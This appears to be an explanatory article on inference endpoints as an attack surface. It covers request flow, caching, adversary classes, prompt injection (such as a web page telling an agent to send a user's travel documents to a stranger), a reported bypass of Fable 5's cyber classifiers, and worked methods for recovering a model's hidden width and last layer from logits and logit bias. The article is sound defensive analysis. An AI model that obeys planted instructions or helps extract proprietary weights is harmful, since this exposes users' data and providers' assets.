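# Inference endpoints as an attack surface: data leakage and control bypass in deployed AI models

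## What an inference endpoint is and what passes through it

An inference endpoint is the interface through which a deployed AI model accepts requests and returns outputs. Inference means running a model after training, the far longer computation that sets the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Most organisations that use a large language model never hold its weights. They send text over the internet to an endpoint run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which returns an answer and charges for both the input and output text.

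An endpoint has to accept input from outsiders to be useful, which is the main reason to suspect it is the most exposed part of a deployed system. Some outsiders will try to extract information such as the model's parameters, its training data or other people's conversations. Others will try to get answers that the company running the model has decided not to give.

Endpoints are older than chatbots. In the 2010s a business could already send a photograph or a row of customer data to a hosted model and get back a label and a score, such as "cat, 0.93". *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, traces two kinds of leakage attack back to those services: copying a model through its predictions, and working out from its answers which records were in its training data. Language models inherit both problems and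 add others. They take free text, in which instructions and data look alike, and many customers share one serving engine. Unlike an image classifier, a language model also has many requests that it ought to refuse.

### One request from start to finish

An online shop, for example, might run a customer-service assistant on a commercial language model. The company that runs the model is the provider. The shop, which builds an application on the model, is the developer. The caller is whoever sends a given request. Here, that is a customer who has logged in to the shop's website and asks whether she can still return a kettle she bought three weeks ago.

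Her message goes first to the shop's server, which identifies her by her login. The server forwards it to the provider with an API key, a long secret string, in the request header. The provider's software checks the key, finds the account it belongs to and applies that account's limits. The provider therefore authenticates the shop, not the customer, and anyone who obtains the key can impersonate the shop. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a catalogue of protections for AI systems, recommends encrypting keys and giving each application its own key, with only the privileges it needs.

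The model has no information about this shop or this kettle, so everything it needs for the answer has to be in the context, which is all the text it reads for that one answer. The shop's server assembles the context, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions: be polite, discuss only orders and returns, never approve a refund after 30 days, keep these instructions confidential. The server then adds the customer's question and anything said earlier in the chat. A search adds a passage from the returns policy. The model can also generate a tool call, a request for other software to do something, such as look up the order, and put the result into the context. Providers may add their own text. OpenAI places a hidden system message first, followed by the tool definitions, the developer's message, and the conversation with its tool results.

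If the order lookup tool can read every customer's orders, so can anyone who steers the model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an early analysis for the security firm NCC Group, concluded that designers should treat the model as a potential attacker and deny it whatever they would deny an attacker. For the shop, that means running the lookup with the customer's own permissions, so that it can return only her orders.

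Software next splits the context into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates, which are often parts of words. Each token becomes a number from a fixed vocabulary. The shop's instructions are supposed to take priority over the customer's question, and her question over a document retrieved by a search. But all three are now parts of one sequence of numbers, and Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces the ranking. Providers train their models to follow it, which creates a strong tendency but doesn't guarantee that they will.

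The model then processes the request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it works through the whole context and calculates intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reusing the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them at every step. These stored results take up a great deal of memory, and *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) reviews the many ways of managing them. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), the memory for one request grows in proportion to the number of tokens times the number of layers in the model times the width of each layer. *Vesta* (2026) puts a single request of 64,000 tokens at 10 gigabytes on a model called Hy3.

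Inference hardware is expensive, so providers keep it busy. The usual method is continuous batching, in which the serving engine adds new requests to a batch already running instead of waiting for the others to finish. A user's request can therefore share a processor with requests from strangers.

Providers save more money with a prefix cache, which keeps intermediate results and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The shop's system prompt and tool definitions are well suited to caching because they are the same for every customer. OpenAI stores the keys and values, not the tokens themselves, and reuses them only if the whole prefix matches. On most of its recent models, writing a prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price and reading it costs a tenth. Processing the same prefix in ten requests therefore costs 2.15 times the ordinary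 price of processing it once, instead of ten times. A cache hit also reduces the time to the first token by up to 80 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. If a provider shared its cache between its customers, one customer could in principle detect a hit on another's cached prefix by timing the response. OpenAI shares its caches only within one organisation, according to *Prompt Caching 101*.

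To choose each new token, the model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the answer so far reads "Yes, for another". To keep the sum short, suppose also that the vocabulary holds only "nine", "ten" and "few", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

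The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, and a line of algebra shows what it gives away:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The second term is the same for every token, so a caller who sees log-probabilities sees the model's logits shifted by a constant. In the example, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with the same spacing as the logits. Developers have legitimate uses for them, such as measuring how strongly a model favours one answer over another, and OpenAI lets callers request them with the answer. However, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that requests for the top 20 log-probabilities work on some models and fail on others.

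Many current models write hidden reasoning before the answer, and the provider does not show this text in full. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. OpenAI withholds the raw text and offers a summary. Anthropic also shows at most a summary, but it returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer's software passes back unchanged in later turns of the conversation.

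Checks can run before, during and after this process. A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that predicts whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. For example, an oversensitive classifier might have stopped the customer if she had asked which acid descales a kettle. Researchers learn most about such a defence from adaptive evaluation, in which attackers know how it works and adjust to it. The shop can also add its own ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks any refund after day 30 regardless of what the model writes.

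After the customer receives the answer, copies of the exchange can remain in logs that help to catch attackers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. Approved customers can have their content excluded under an arrangement called zero data retention. In August 2026, the two largest American providers took different approaches to retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to require 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI conceded that its existing zero-retention checks assess each interaction separately, while some misuse shows only across several. To address this, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) set out an automated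 review of related interactions that sends the company a narrow alert and leaves the text under the customer's control.

The last item is the record of tokens used for billing. A sample record in OpenAI's guide shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning. The developer pays for all 1,186 output tokens, although a customer could read only 162 of them. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning and warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. The developer has no way to recount the tokens.

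### Layers, parties and what each wants protected

Zhou and colleagues sort this machinery into five layers, ordered from the provider's assets outwards, so the kettle question enters at the fourth layer.

| Layer | What happens there | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Training data, base model and customised versions come together; the weights live here | Provider, with outside suppliers |
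| Serving engine | Requests from many customers share processors and caches | Provider |
| Interface | Software checks keys, enforces limits and policies, returns tokens and sometimes log-probabilities, and counts usage | Provider |
| Context assembly | System prompt, user input, documents and tool results become one text | Developer |
| Output and downstream use | People read the answer, tools act on it, and text travels onwards | Whoever receives the output |

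The right-hand column describes a public API. Banks, hospitals and governments often have the weights run in an environment they control or audit. Other developers buy access through a reseller or a gateway. A gateway is software that routes requests between applications and model providers, and it often stores access keys. If the shop buys access this way, it has to trust one more party and cannot easily check which model the gateway has called.

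Each party wants different things protected, depending on what it has put in. The provider has its weights, architecture details, computing capacity, and the model's behaviour, meaning the policies the model should follow. The shop has its system prompt, tool definitions, documents and budget. The customer has her messages, any files she uploads and the answers she gets. People whose writing ended up in the training data also have a stake, although most of them never signed an agreement with any of these parties. These interests do not fully align. For example, the provider protects the customer's conversation from other customers, but is also the party best able to read it.

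### Adversaries, by what they can reach

Zhou and colleagues identify five boundaries across which parties have no particular reason to trust each other: between client and interface, between different customers' requests in the serving engine, between instructions and other text in the context, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. They classify adversaries by the boundaries they cross and the access they have, which is more useful to a defender than ranking them by skill.

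The most familiar adversary can only send requests and read the returned text, and perhaps log-probabilities. The adversary's budget and the provider's limits cap the number of requests. Any of the shop's customers could be in this position.

An attacker can plant text in a product review, web page or email and wait for an assistant to read it on someone else's behalf, without having to send anything to the endpoint. An observer of timing or traffic doesn't see or alter other customers' text, but can measure how quickly shared hardware answers requests the observer sends, or watch the sizes of encrypted packets on the network. A fine-tuning customer can change the model by uploading training examples through the provider's service.

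The provider or reseller may also be dishonest. It sees every prompt and output, and can serve something other than what the customer is paying for. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for honest service. The outputs must follow the same distribution as those of the model in the contract, within an agreed tolerance for small numerical differences from batching and hardware, and the bill must equal the published price applied to the tokens the service actually consumed. A customer can't check either condition from individual answers, but statistical tests on many answers can help check the first. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested nine commercial providers of Meta's openly released Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs differed in distribution from those of Meta's own weights. The test cannot establish a motive, but a developer who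 had tuned an application to the original model would want to know about the difference in either case.

Zhou and colleagues add a sixth class, the supply-chain attacker, who corrupts training data or model files before the provider puts them behind an endpoint. One person can belong to several classes at once.

Researchers have studied these adversaries very unevenly. Of the 120 studies in the survey, 65 consider the caller who can only send requests and three consider the fine-tuning customer. Only four of the 70 attack and measurement studies involve the observer of timing or traffic. The survey describes its counts for the observer as a lower bound, and a small count for any of these adversaries is poor evidence that an attack is hard.

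### Leakage and control bypass

Leakage happens when an endpoint discloses something that the provider, the developer, a user or a person in the training data meant to withhold. It can happen without an attack. Models memorise some of their training text, meaning that they store it in their parameters in a form they can reproduce. A model that recites a stranger's phone number from that text to an ordinary user has leaked it. Leakage need not be verbatim. In membership inference, someone uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given record was in its training data. In distillation, someone trains one model on another's outputs, which leaks learned behaviour if the original model's owner objects.

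Control bypass means getting a model to produce output or take an action that a provider's or developer's rule should have prevented. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer a request its provider's policy forbids. Prompt injection is input that a model treats as instructions, against the intent of the developer or user.

Data leakage and control bypass can each occur alone. A caller who infers facts about the model's parameters from log-probabilities that the interface openly returns has caused a leak, but may not have broken any rule about what the model can say. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund on day 40 has bypassed a control without learning any secret. Planted text can cause both at once. If a product review makes the assistant send the customer's order history to an outside address, her data has leaked and the assistant has taken an action the shop's rules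 should have prevented.

Some failures are neither data leakage nor control bypass. In the softmax example, the software had about a one in four chance of drawing "ten" instead of "nine", and the assistant would then have given the customer the wrong deadline. That would have been a reliability failure, because no confidential information would have come out and nobody would have bypassed a control. Zhou and colleagues also leave errors without an adversary out of their survey. A reseller who secretly swaps in a cheaper model falls outside both definitions too. He has broken a contract, but he may still keep the shop's system prompt confidential.

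## Whether the endpoint is the most exposed part of a deployed system

Part of a system is exposed if people who might harm it can reach it, can try attacks with little effort and stand to gain when one succeeds. Five premises make a strong case that the endpoint is the most exposed part by this measure. Outsiders can reach the endpoint but not the weights or the databases. Every answer depends on assets that somebody wants to protect. Free text does not separate instructions from data. A single hostile request can look like ordinary use. One deployment serves everyone, so an attacker can reuse a bypass that works. All five are roughly true, but most objections to them rest on the fact that attackers have other ways in.

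### The premises and their objections

Anyone with an account at the online shop can send text to its assistant. Strangers have no login for the machines that store the model's weights, but some attackers are insiders. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights. Two of them, model extraction and distillation, use the model's answers, and a third uses a prompt to make the provider's software run code. Most of the others don't involve the endpoint. They include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment and breaking in with weapons. The experts disagreed about how feasible many of these methods are, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, which helps the provider because copying them is easier to notice.

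Outsiders can also get in through an insider's access. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The weak point was the contractor's access, but it led to an endpoint, and the group seems to have gained use of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

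The premise that answers depend on protected assets is the hardest to dispute, because the weights and everything in the context shape each reply. Each reply therefore carries some information about those assets, though usually very little. However, an attacker who corrupts the assets beforehand doesn't need to extract anything from the replies. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Loading any of them runs code that does its damage on the downloader's machine, possibly before any caller has sent a request. A developer's know-how is also valuable, and thieves can take it from staff and internal documents. RAND later counted 44 ways to steal such "algorithmic insights", which it considers harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed.

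Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and badly written software runs it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes both as failures to keep data apart from commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed data to the database separately, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says that detecting injections, training models to favour instructions and marking text as data all impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that lacks one. The agency therefore thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC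 Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

This shows that the model is easy to confuse, but not that an attacker will call the endpoint, because an attacker can also exploit the same weakness with planted text.

Hostile and ordinary requests can be very similar, as Anthropic's Fable 5 shows. The company released the model on June 9th 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Defenders make much the same requests when fixing their own software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

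Attackers can be even harder to detect when they exploit ordinary security failures. Someone with a stolen API key appears to be the customer who owns it, and someone who copies files from a badly configured cloud store may send no request to the model at all. Providers also don't have to judge each request alone. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software-security foundation, recommends logging inputs, outputs and request rates and looking for connections between them over time. This should help much more against an attack that takes thousands of attempts than against one that works on the first try.

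The Fable 5 episode is also relevant to the premise that one deployment serves everyone, because a single reported bypass led, through a government order, to an interruption for every customer. After learning of Amazon's report, the American government imposed export controls on June 12th that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1st, after the government had lifted the controls.

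A shared deployment makes a bypass more valuable while it works, but it also lets the provider fix the bypass for everyone at once, without waiting for thousands of customers to install an update. That advantage is lost if the finder keeps the bypass private. The harm also depends on what the bypass unlocks. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company was assessing its own product, but if it is right, the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

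### Four deployments

The case for calling the endpoint the most exposed part is strongest for a closed model with a public API. Here the endpoint stands between a very large number of strangers and the weights, the provider's policies, other customers' data and expensive computing capacity. Its controls can limit how much each caller learns and how fast, but they don't protect the weights where they are kept elsewhere. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* gives RAND's list of environments that need protection: training, research, internal deployment, on-premises deployment and the public API. Theft of the weights from any of them would be far worse than most bypasses, because the thief could run the model with no classifier, rate limit or log. The thief would also avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78m for GPT-4, and pay only for inference, which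 RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Much of this reasoning no longer applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Suppose the shop switches to a hosted copy of Meta's Llama. Attackers can get the parameters without going through the endpoint, and RAND points out that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. The endpoint also can't stop someone determined to get forbidden answers from Llama, because they can run it at home without the host's checks. They can practise attacks on their own copy too. OWASP warns that many input attacks become far easier for someone who can inspect the model, and that limits on access and volume don't help when the attacker can work on the same model or a similar one elsewhere.

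Even when the model's weights are public, the shop must still secure its endpoint to protect customers' messages, order records, the system prompt and any private version of the model trained on its own data, and to keep attackers from running up its bill. A jailbreak would still embarrass the shop even if the same answer were available elsewhere. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), drawn from the company's annual study of data breaches, found similar rates of security incidents for open-source models and those from outside vendors. Publishing the weights leaves the surrounding application about as easy to build insecurely.

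An internal company endpoint has far fewer callers. A firm might run an assistant for its staff that searches personnel files, contracts and email. The network and the login keep most strangers out, so the likely adversaries are employees, contractors and anyone who has taken over one of their accounts. If the assistant searches with its own broad permissions, an employee who asks about a colleague's salary may get an answer that the personnel system would have blocked. RAND's catalogue of controls has a separate list for internal operations, which recommends restricting the interface to authorised users, auditing how they use it and limiting which internal services the model can reach.

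Even a well-guarded internal endpoint does not constrain its administrators. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an insider with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores or deployment settings, who can therefore read conversations or weaken a policy without querying the model. Familiar remedies include dividing duties between people and requiring approval for changes. IBM reports that only 40 per cent of the organisations in its study used access controls on AI models and data.

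An agent that reads a hostile web page is the hardest case for the claim that the endpoint is the most exposed part of a deployed system. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. A user might ask one to compare hotels, and a page it opens might contain instructions to send her travel documents to a stranger. The user has a valid account, her request is innocent and her request rate is normal. Checks on the caller's identity and behaviour therefore don't reveal the attacker, who has no account to suspend.

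When an agent reads a page containing a planted instruction, the provider can screen the page's text, because the agent's software sends it to the model as part of the context. Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The NCSC similarly recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", which an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. If the agent cannot send files to new addresses, a planted instruction to do so fails even when the model follows it.

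It is more useful to say that this attacker enters where the application assembles the context than to count web pages, documents and tool results as parts of the endpoint because their text eventually passes through it. The broader definition could support the claim that the endpoint is the most exposed part, but it would make almost every attack on a language model an attack on the endpoint by definition. A defender would then learn nothing about where to put the next control.

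### What counts of studies and breaches can show

Published research appears to focus heavily on the endpoint. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 65 studies (54.2 per cent) consider a caller who can only send requests. By a count of the survey's table, such callers appear in 14 of its 25 attack classes, from jailbreaks to the recovery of training data. For 11 of those 14, the table records at least one test on a production service.

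Those counts show that an attacker who can query an endpoint has many different attacks to try. They cannot show that the endpoint is more exposed than the rest of the system, because Zhou and colleagues excluded general cloud and hardware security unless it interacted with model services. The percentages also depend on how Zhou and colleagues collected the studies. They included only representative studies of jailbreaks, prompt injection and similar attacks on behaviour, but ran extra searches for work on timing leaks and dishonest providers. They say that the percentages describe only the studies they collected.

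Researchers also favor attacks that are convenient to study. A graduate student can buy access to a commercial model, test an attack in an afternoon and publish the result, but can't bribe an engineer at an AI company as an experiment. Dozens of papers may therefore examine an attack that has never cost anyone money, while no paper may cover a serious theft. Several national security experts told RAND that the victims or governments involved had never made public the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of.

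Breach records come closer to measuring harm. IBM's 2026 study covered 602 breached organisations, and roughly one in five (about 120) reported an attack on an AI model or application. Of those, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and misconfigured cloud services, at 27 per cent each, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The previous year's edition had similar results, with supply-chain compromises, including apps, APIs and plug-ins, causing 30 per cent of AI security incidents, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

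IBM's cost figures give more support to the view that the endpoint is the most exposed part of a system. The most expensive incidents involving AI were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's outputs, at an average of $6.07m, and prompt injection, at $5.89m. The average for all breaches was $4.99m. The averages for AI incidents must rest on small groups, since only about 120 organisations reported any attack on AI. "Compromised APIs" could also include some inference endpoints, so the categories don't cleanly separate attacks on a model from failures around it. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the figures can't be used to estimate how likely a typical endpoint is to suffer one. IBM also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells security products, although its finding that familiar weaknesses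 cause many AI breaches does little to promote new kinds of defence.

### Exposure and damage

Expected loss depends on how often people attack, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop's assistant receives 100,000 hostile requests a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs $50 in an improper refund. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If the shop also has a one in 500 chance each year of having its customer database stolen by another route, at a cost of $5m, that adds an expected loss of $10,000. The endpoint could therefore receive nearly all the attacks and still account for the smaller loss. If the assistant had permission to read the whole database, a single successful request could cost as much as the theft.

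When a model is open to the public, its endpoint is therefore usually the part that outsiders with no inside help can reach most easily and test most often. A breach there would not necessarily do the most damage.

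## Recovering model parameters from output probabilities

A model calculates its scores from its parameters, often using a publicly known formula, so a caller who collects enough scores can sometimes work backwards to the parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers did this to simple models on commercial services and recovered some of them completely.

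### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a common way to predict a yes or a no, such as whether a customer will return a kettle, from d numbers about the case. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of d inputs, w is the list of d weights and b is the constant. Rearranging the formula gives:

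log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The caller chooses x and sees p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. The caller can find all the unknowns from d + 1 equations, provided that none follows from the others. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.269 for (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The left-hand sides come to −1, 1 and −0.5, so the constant is −1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5. These are all the model's parameters.

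Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then attacked them. Copying the larger of two logistic regressions on Amazon took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Google's minimum charge for querying a customer's model was then 50 cents per thousand queries. At that rate, 1,485 queries would have cost 74 cents.

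An obvious defence is to return only the label, without the score. Tramèr and colleagues still built copies of models restricted in this way that matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Withholding scores made copying harder without preventing it, and the same has been partly true of language models.

### Why a language model's scores reveal its width

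Nobody knows how to solve for a whole language model in this way, because it has billions of parameters arranged in many layers with non-linear steps between them. The last layer is an exception because it is linear.

Just before it scores the vocabulary, the model has condensed the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. From here on, d stands for the length of that list, known as the hidden width. A matrix W, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state, turns h into the logits:

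z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Each output therefore contains tens of thousands of scores that depend on only a few thousand numbers.

For example, in a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two, the rows of W could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Hidden state h | Logits z = Wh |
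|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (2, 5) | (2, 5, 7, −1) |

The third logit vector is 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, because the third hidden state is the same combination of the first two. A caller who sees only the right-hand column can discover this, and will find that every later logit vector is also a combination of the first two. The four logits can vary in only two independent ways, so the hidden width must be two.

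In general, if n logit vectors form the columns of a matrix Q and the matching hidden states form the columns of H, then Q = WH. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent columns it contains, and the rank of WH cannot exceed d. As the caller collects varied outputs, the rank of Q rises until it reaches d and then stops.

Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. The two differ by a constant that varies from one output to the next, but the caller can remove it by subtracting each vector's average from its entries. In the toy case, the three adjusted vectors keep the same 2.6 and −0.2 relationship.

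Computers round numbers, so real outputs are never exact combinations of one another. Researchers instead use singular value decomposition, which measures how far a set of vectors spreads in each independent direction, and count the directions before the spread drops sharply. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models whose widths they knew. Five of their estimates were right or off by one. For the sixth model, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, then inspected the model and found that it used only 757 dimensions.

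The same scores also yield W, but in unknown coordinates. In the toy model, halve the first column of W and double the first number in every hidden state. The first hidden state becomes (2, 2), the rows become (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, −1), and the logits are still (1, 2, 3, 0). More generally, for any invertible d-by-d matrix S:

(WS⁻¹)(Sh) = Wh

The caller cannot determine S from any set of outputs, which leaves d² numbers unknown. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, which narrows the possibilities. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the hidden states then lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid, whose shape determines S except for a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues made this refinement work on a model with 14 million parameters, but thought it would take too much computation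 for large production models.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

Commercial interfaces never returned the full list of logits, and typically showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But OpenAI and Google offered a logit bias setting, which lets developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop a model using a certain word. A caller could bring any token into the top five by adding a large enough bias, then subtract that known bias from the result. By repeating this over many requests, the caller could recover the scores of the entire vocabulary.

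Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, got the company's permission to try this on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

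Recovering the width costs less than recovering W because it requires scores for only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They left out the other models to protect those models' weights. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo is for the instruct version. The other version would have cost about four times as much.

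Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a width for gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the measurement. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 remains a plausible guess. Their estimate of about 7 billion active parameters depends on that guess and on the model having ordinary proportions.

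Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in giving customers a way to check on providers. In the toy model, the third logit always equals the first plus the second, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second. An output that breaks these rules must have come from a different W. Real models have thousands of such rules, which together identify the model. An output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fitted the rules for that checkpoint and none of the others the researchers compared.

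A customer can also use the rules to guess what kind of change a provider has made. If the scores change but the rules hold, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the rules change completely, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. A provider could defeat the identity test by slightly fine-tuning someone else's model, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model is original.

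### The layers underneath

Neither team recovered a working model. In LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is less than 2 per cent of the parameters. W is also unusable without hidden states, and the layers that produce them are still on the provider's servers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer beneath it, because the steps in between are non-linear.

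Khilar argues that no better method will solve this, because different lower layers can produce identical outputs. In a toy network, she could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one weight matrix without affecting any logit. But the inputs in that network occupied only eight of 64 dimensions, and she leaves open whether a similar result holds for realistic models. The argument also matters less if a thief only wants a working copy, because any parameters that always give the same outputs will do. The stronger reason to think the lower layers are safe from this kind of attack is that nobody has published a practical method for finding any suitable set of parameters through so many non-linear steps.

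The immediate loss to the provider was therefore small. An attacker learned the model's width, which hints at its size, and one layer, which might help with some other attack. OpenAI and Google still had reason to act, because the secrecy of their parameters had depended partly on two settings they had introduced for unrelated purposes.

### What providers changed and what interfaces return in 2026

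After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. Callers could still use either feature, but they could no longer use logit bias to bring an unlikely token into the results and read its log-probability. Google also changed its interface. OpenAI had made a similar fix in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the output.

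Without a logit bias, a list of 20 log-probabilities is far too short for the rank calculation. To detect a width of 4,096, a caller needs more than 4,096 scores per output, for the same tokens each time. In the toy model, a caller who could see only the first two logits would get (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 5) from the three outputs. Vectors of two numbers can't have a rank above two, so the caller couldn't tell whether the hidden width was two or 2,000.

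The fix makes the attack require more queries but doesn't rule it out. A caller who can set a bias can still see which token is returned as the bias changes, and infer the scores from that. The best method that Carlini and colleagues found needed 3.7 queries per score, while the original attack obtained four scores per query. Finlayson and colleagues warn that fewer queries are needed once anyone has mapped a model's output space, because later callers can use the map to work out a full output from about d scores. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this would cut the queries per output from 20,000 to 800 when log-probabilities are available. Removing logit bias would block every method either team knew of, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak scores. A list of banned words could replace one common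 use of the bias, but developers could no longer use the bias to steer a model's style or format.

Model APIs in 2026 differ widely in how many output probabilities they return. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, list none for GPT-5 or Claude, the top five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and the top 20 for GPT-4 and Gemini. They give no reasons, and the absence of probabilities is weak evidence that a provider was responding to these attacks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned between five and 20 log-probabilities. Many of those endpoints served open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose last layer anyone can download.

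Shortening the list of returned log-probabilities protects W better than it protects the model's behaviour. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) measures what remains hidden. If the visible tokens' probabilities add up to 98 per cent, the other tokens share the remaining 2 per cent, and any two distributions that fit what the caller saw can differ by at most that much. Someone training an imitation therefore learns nearly everything about the model's next-token choice on that prompt, but almost nothing about the model's width.

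### Noise, rounding and withheld scores

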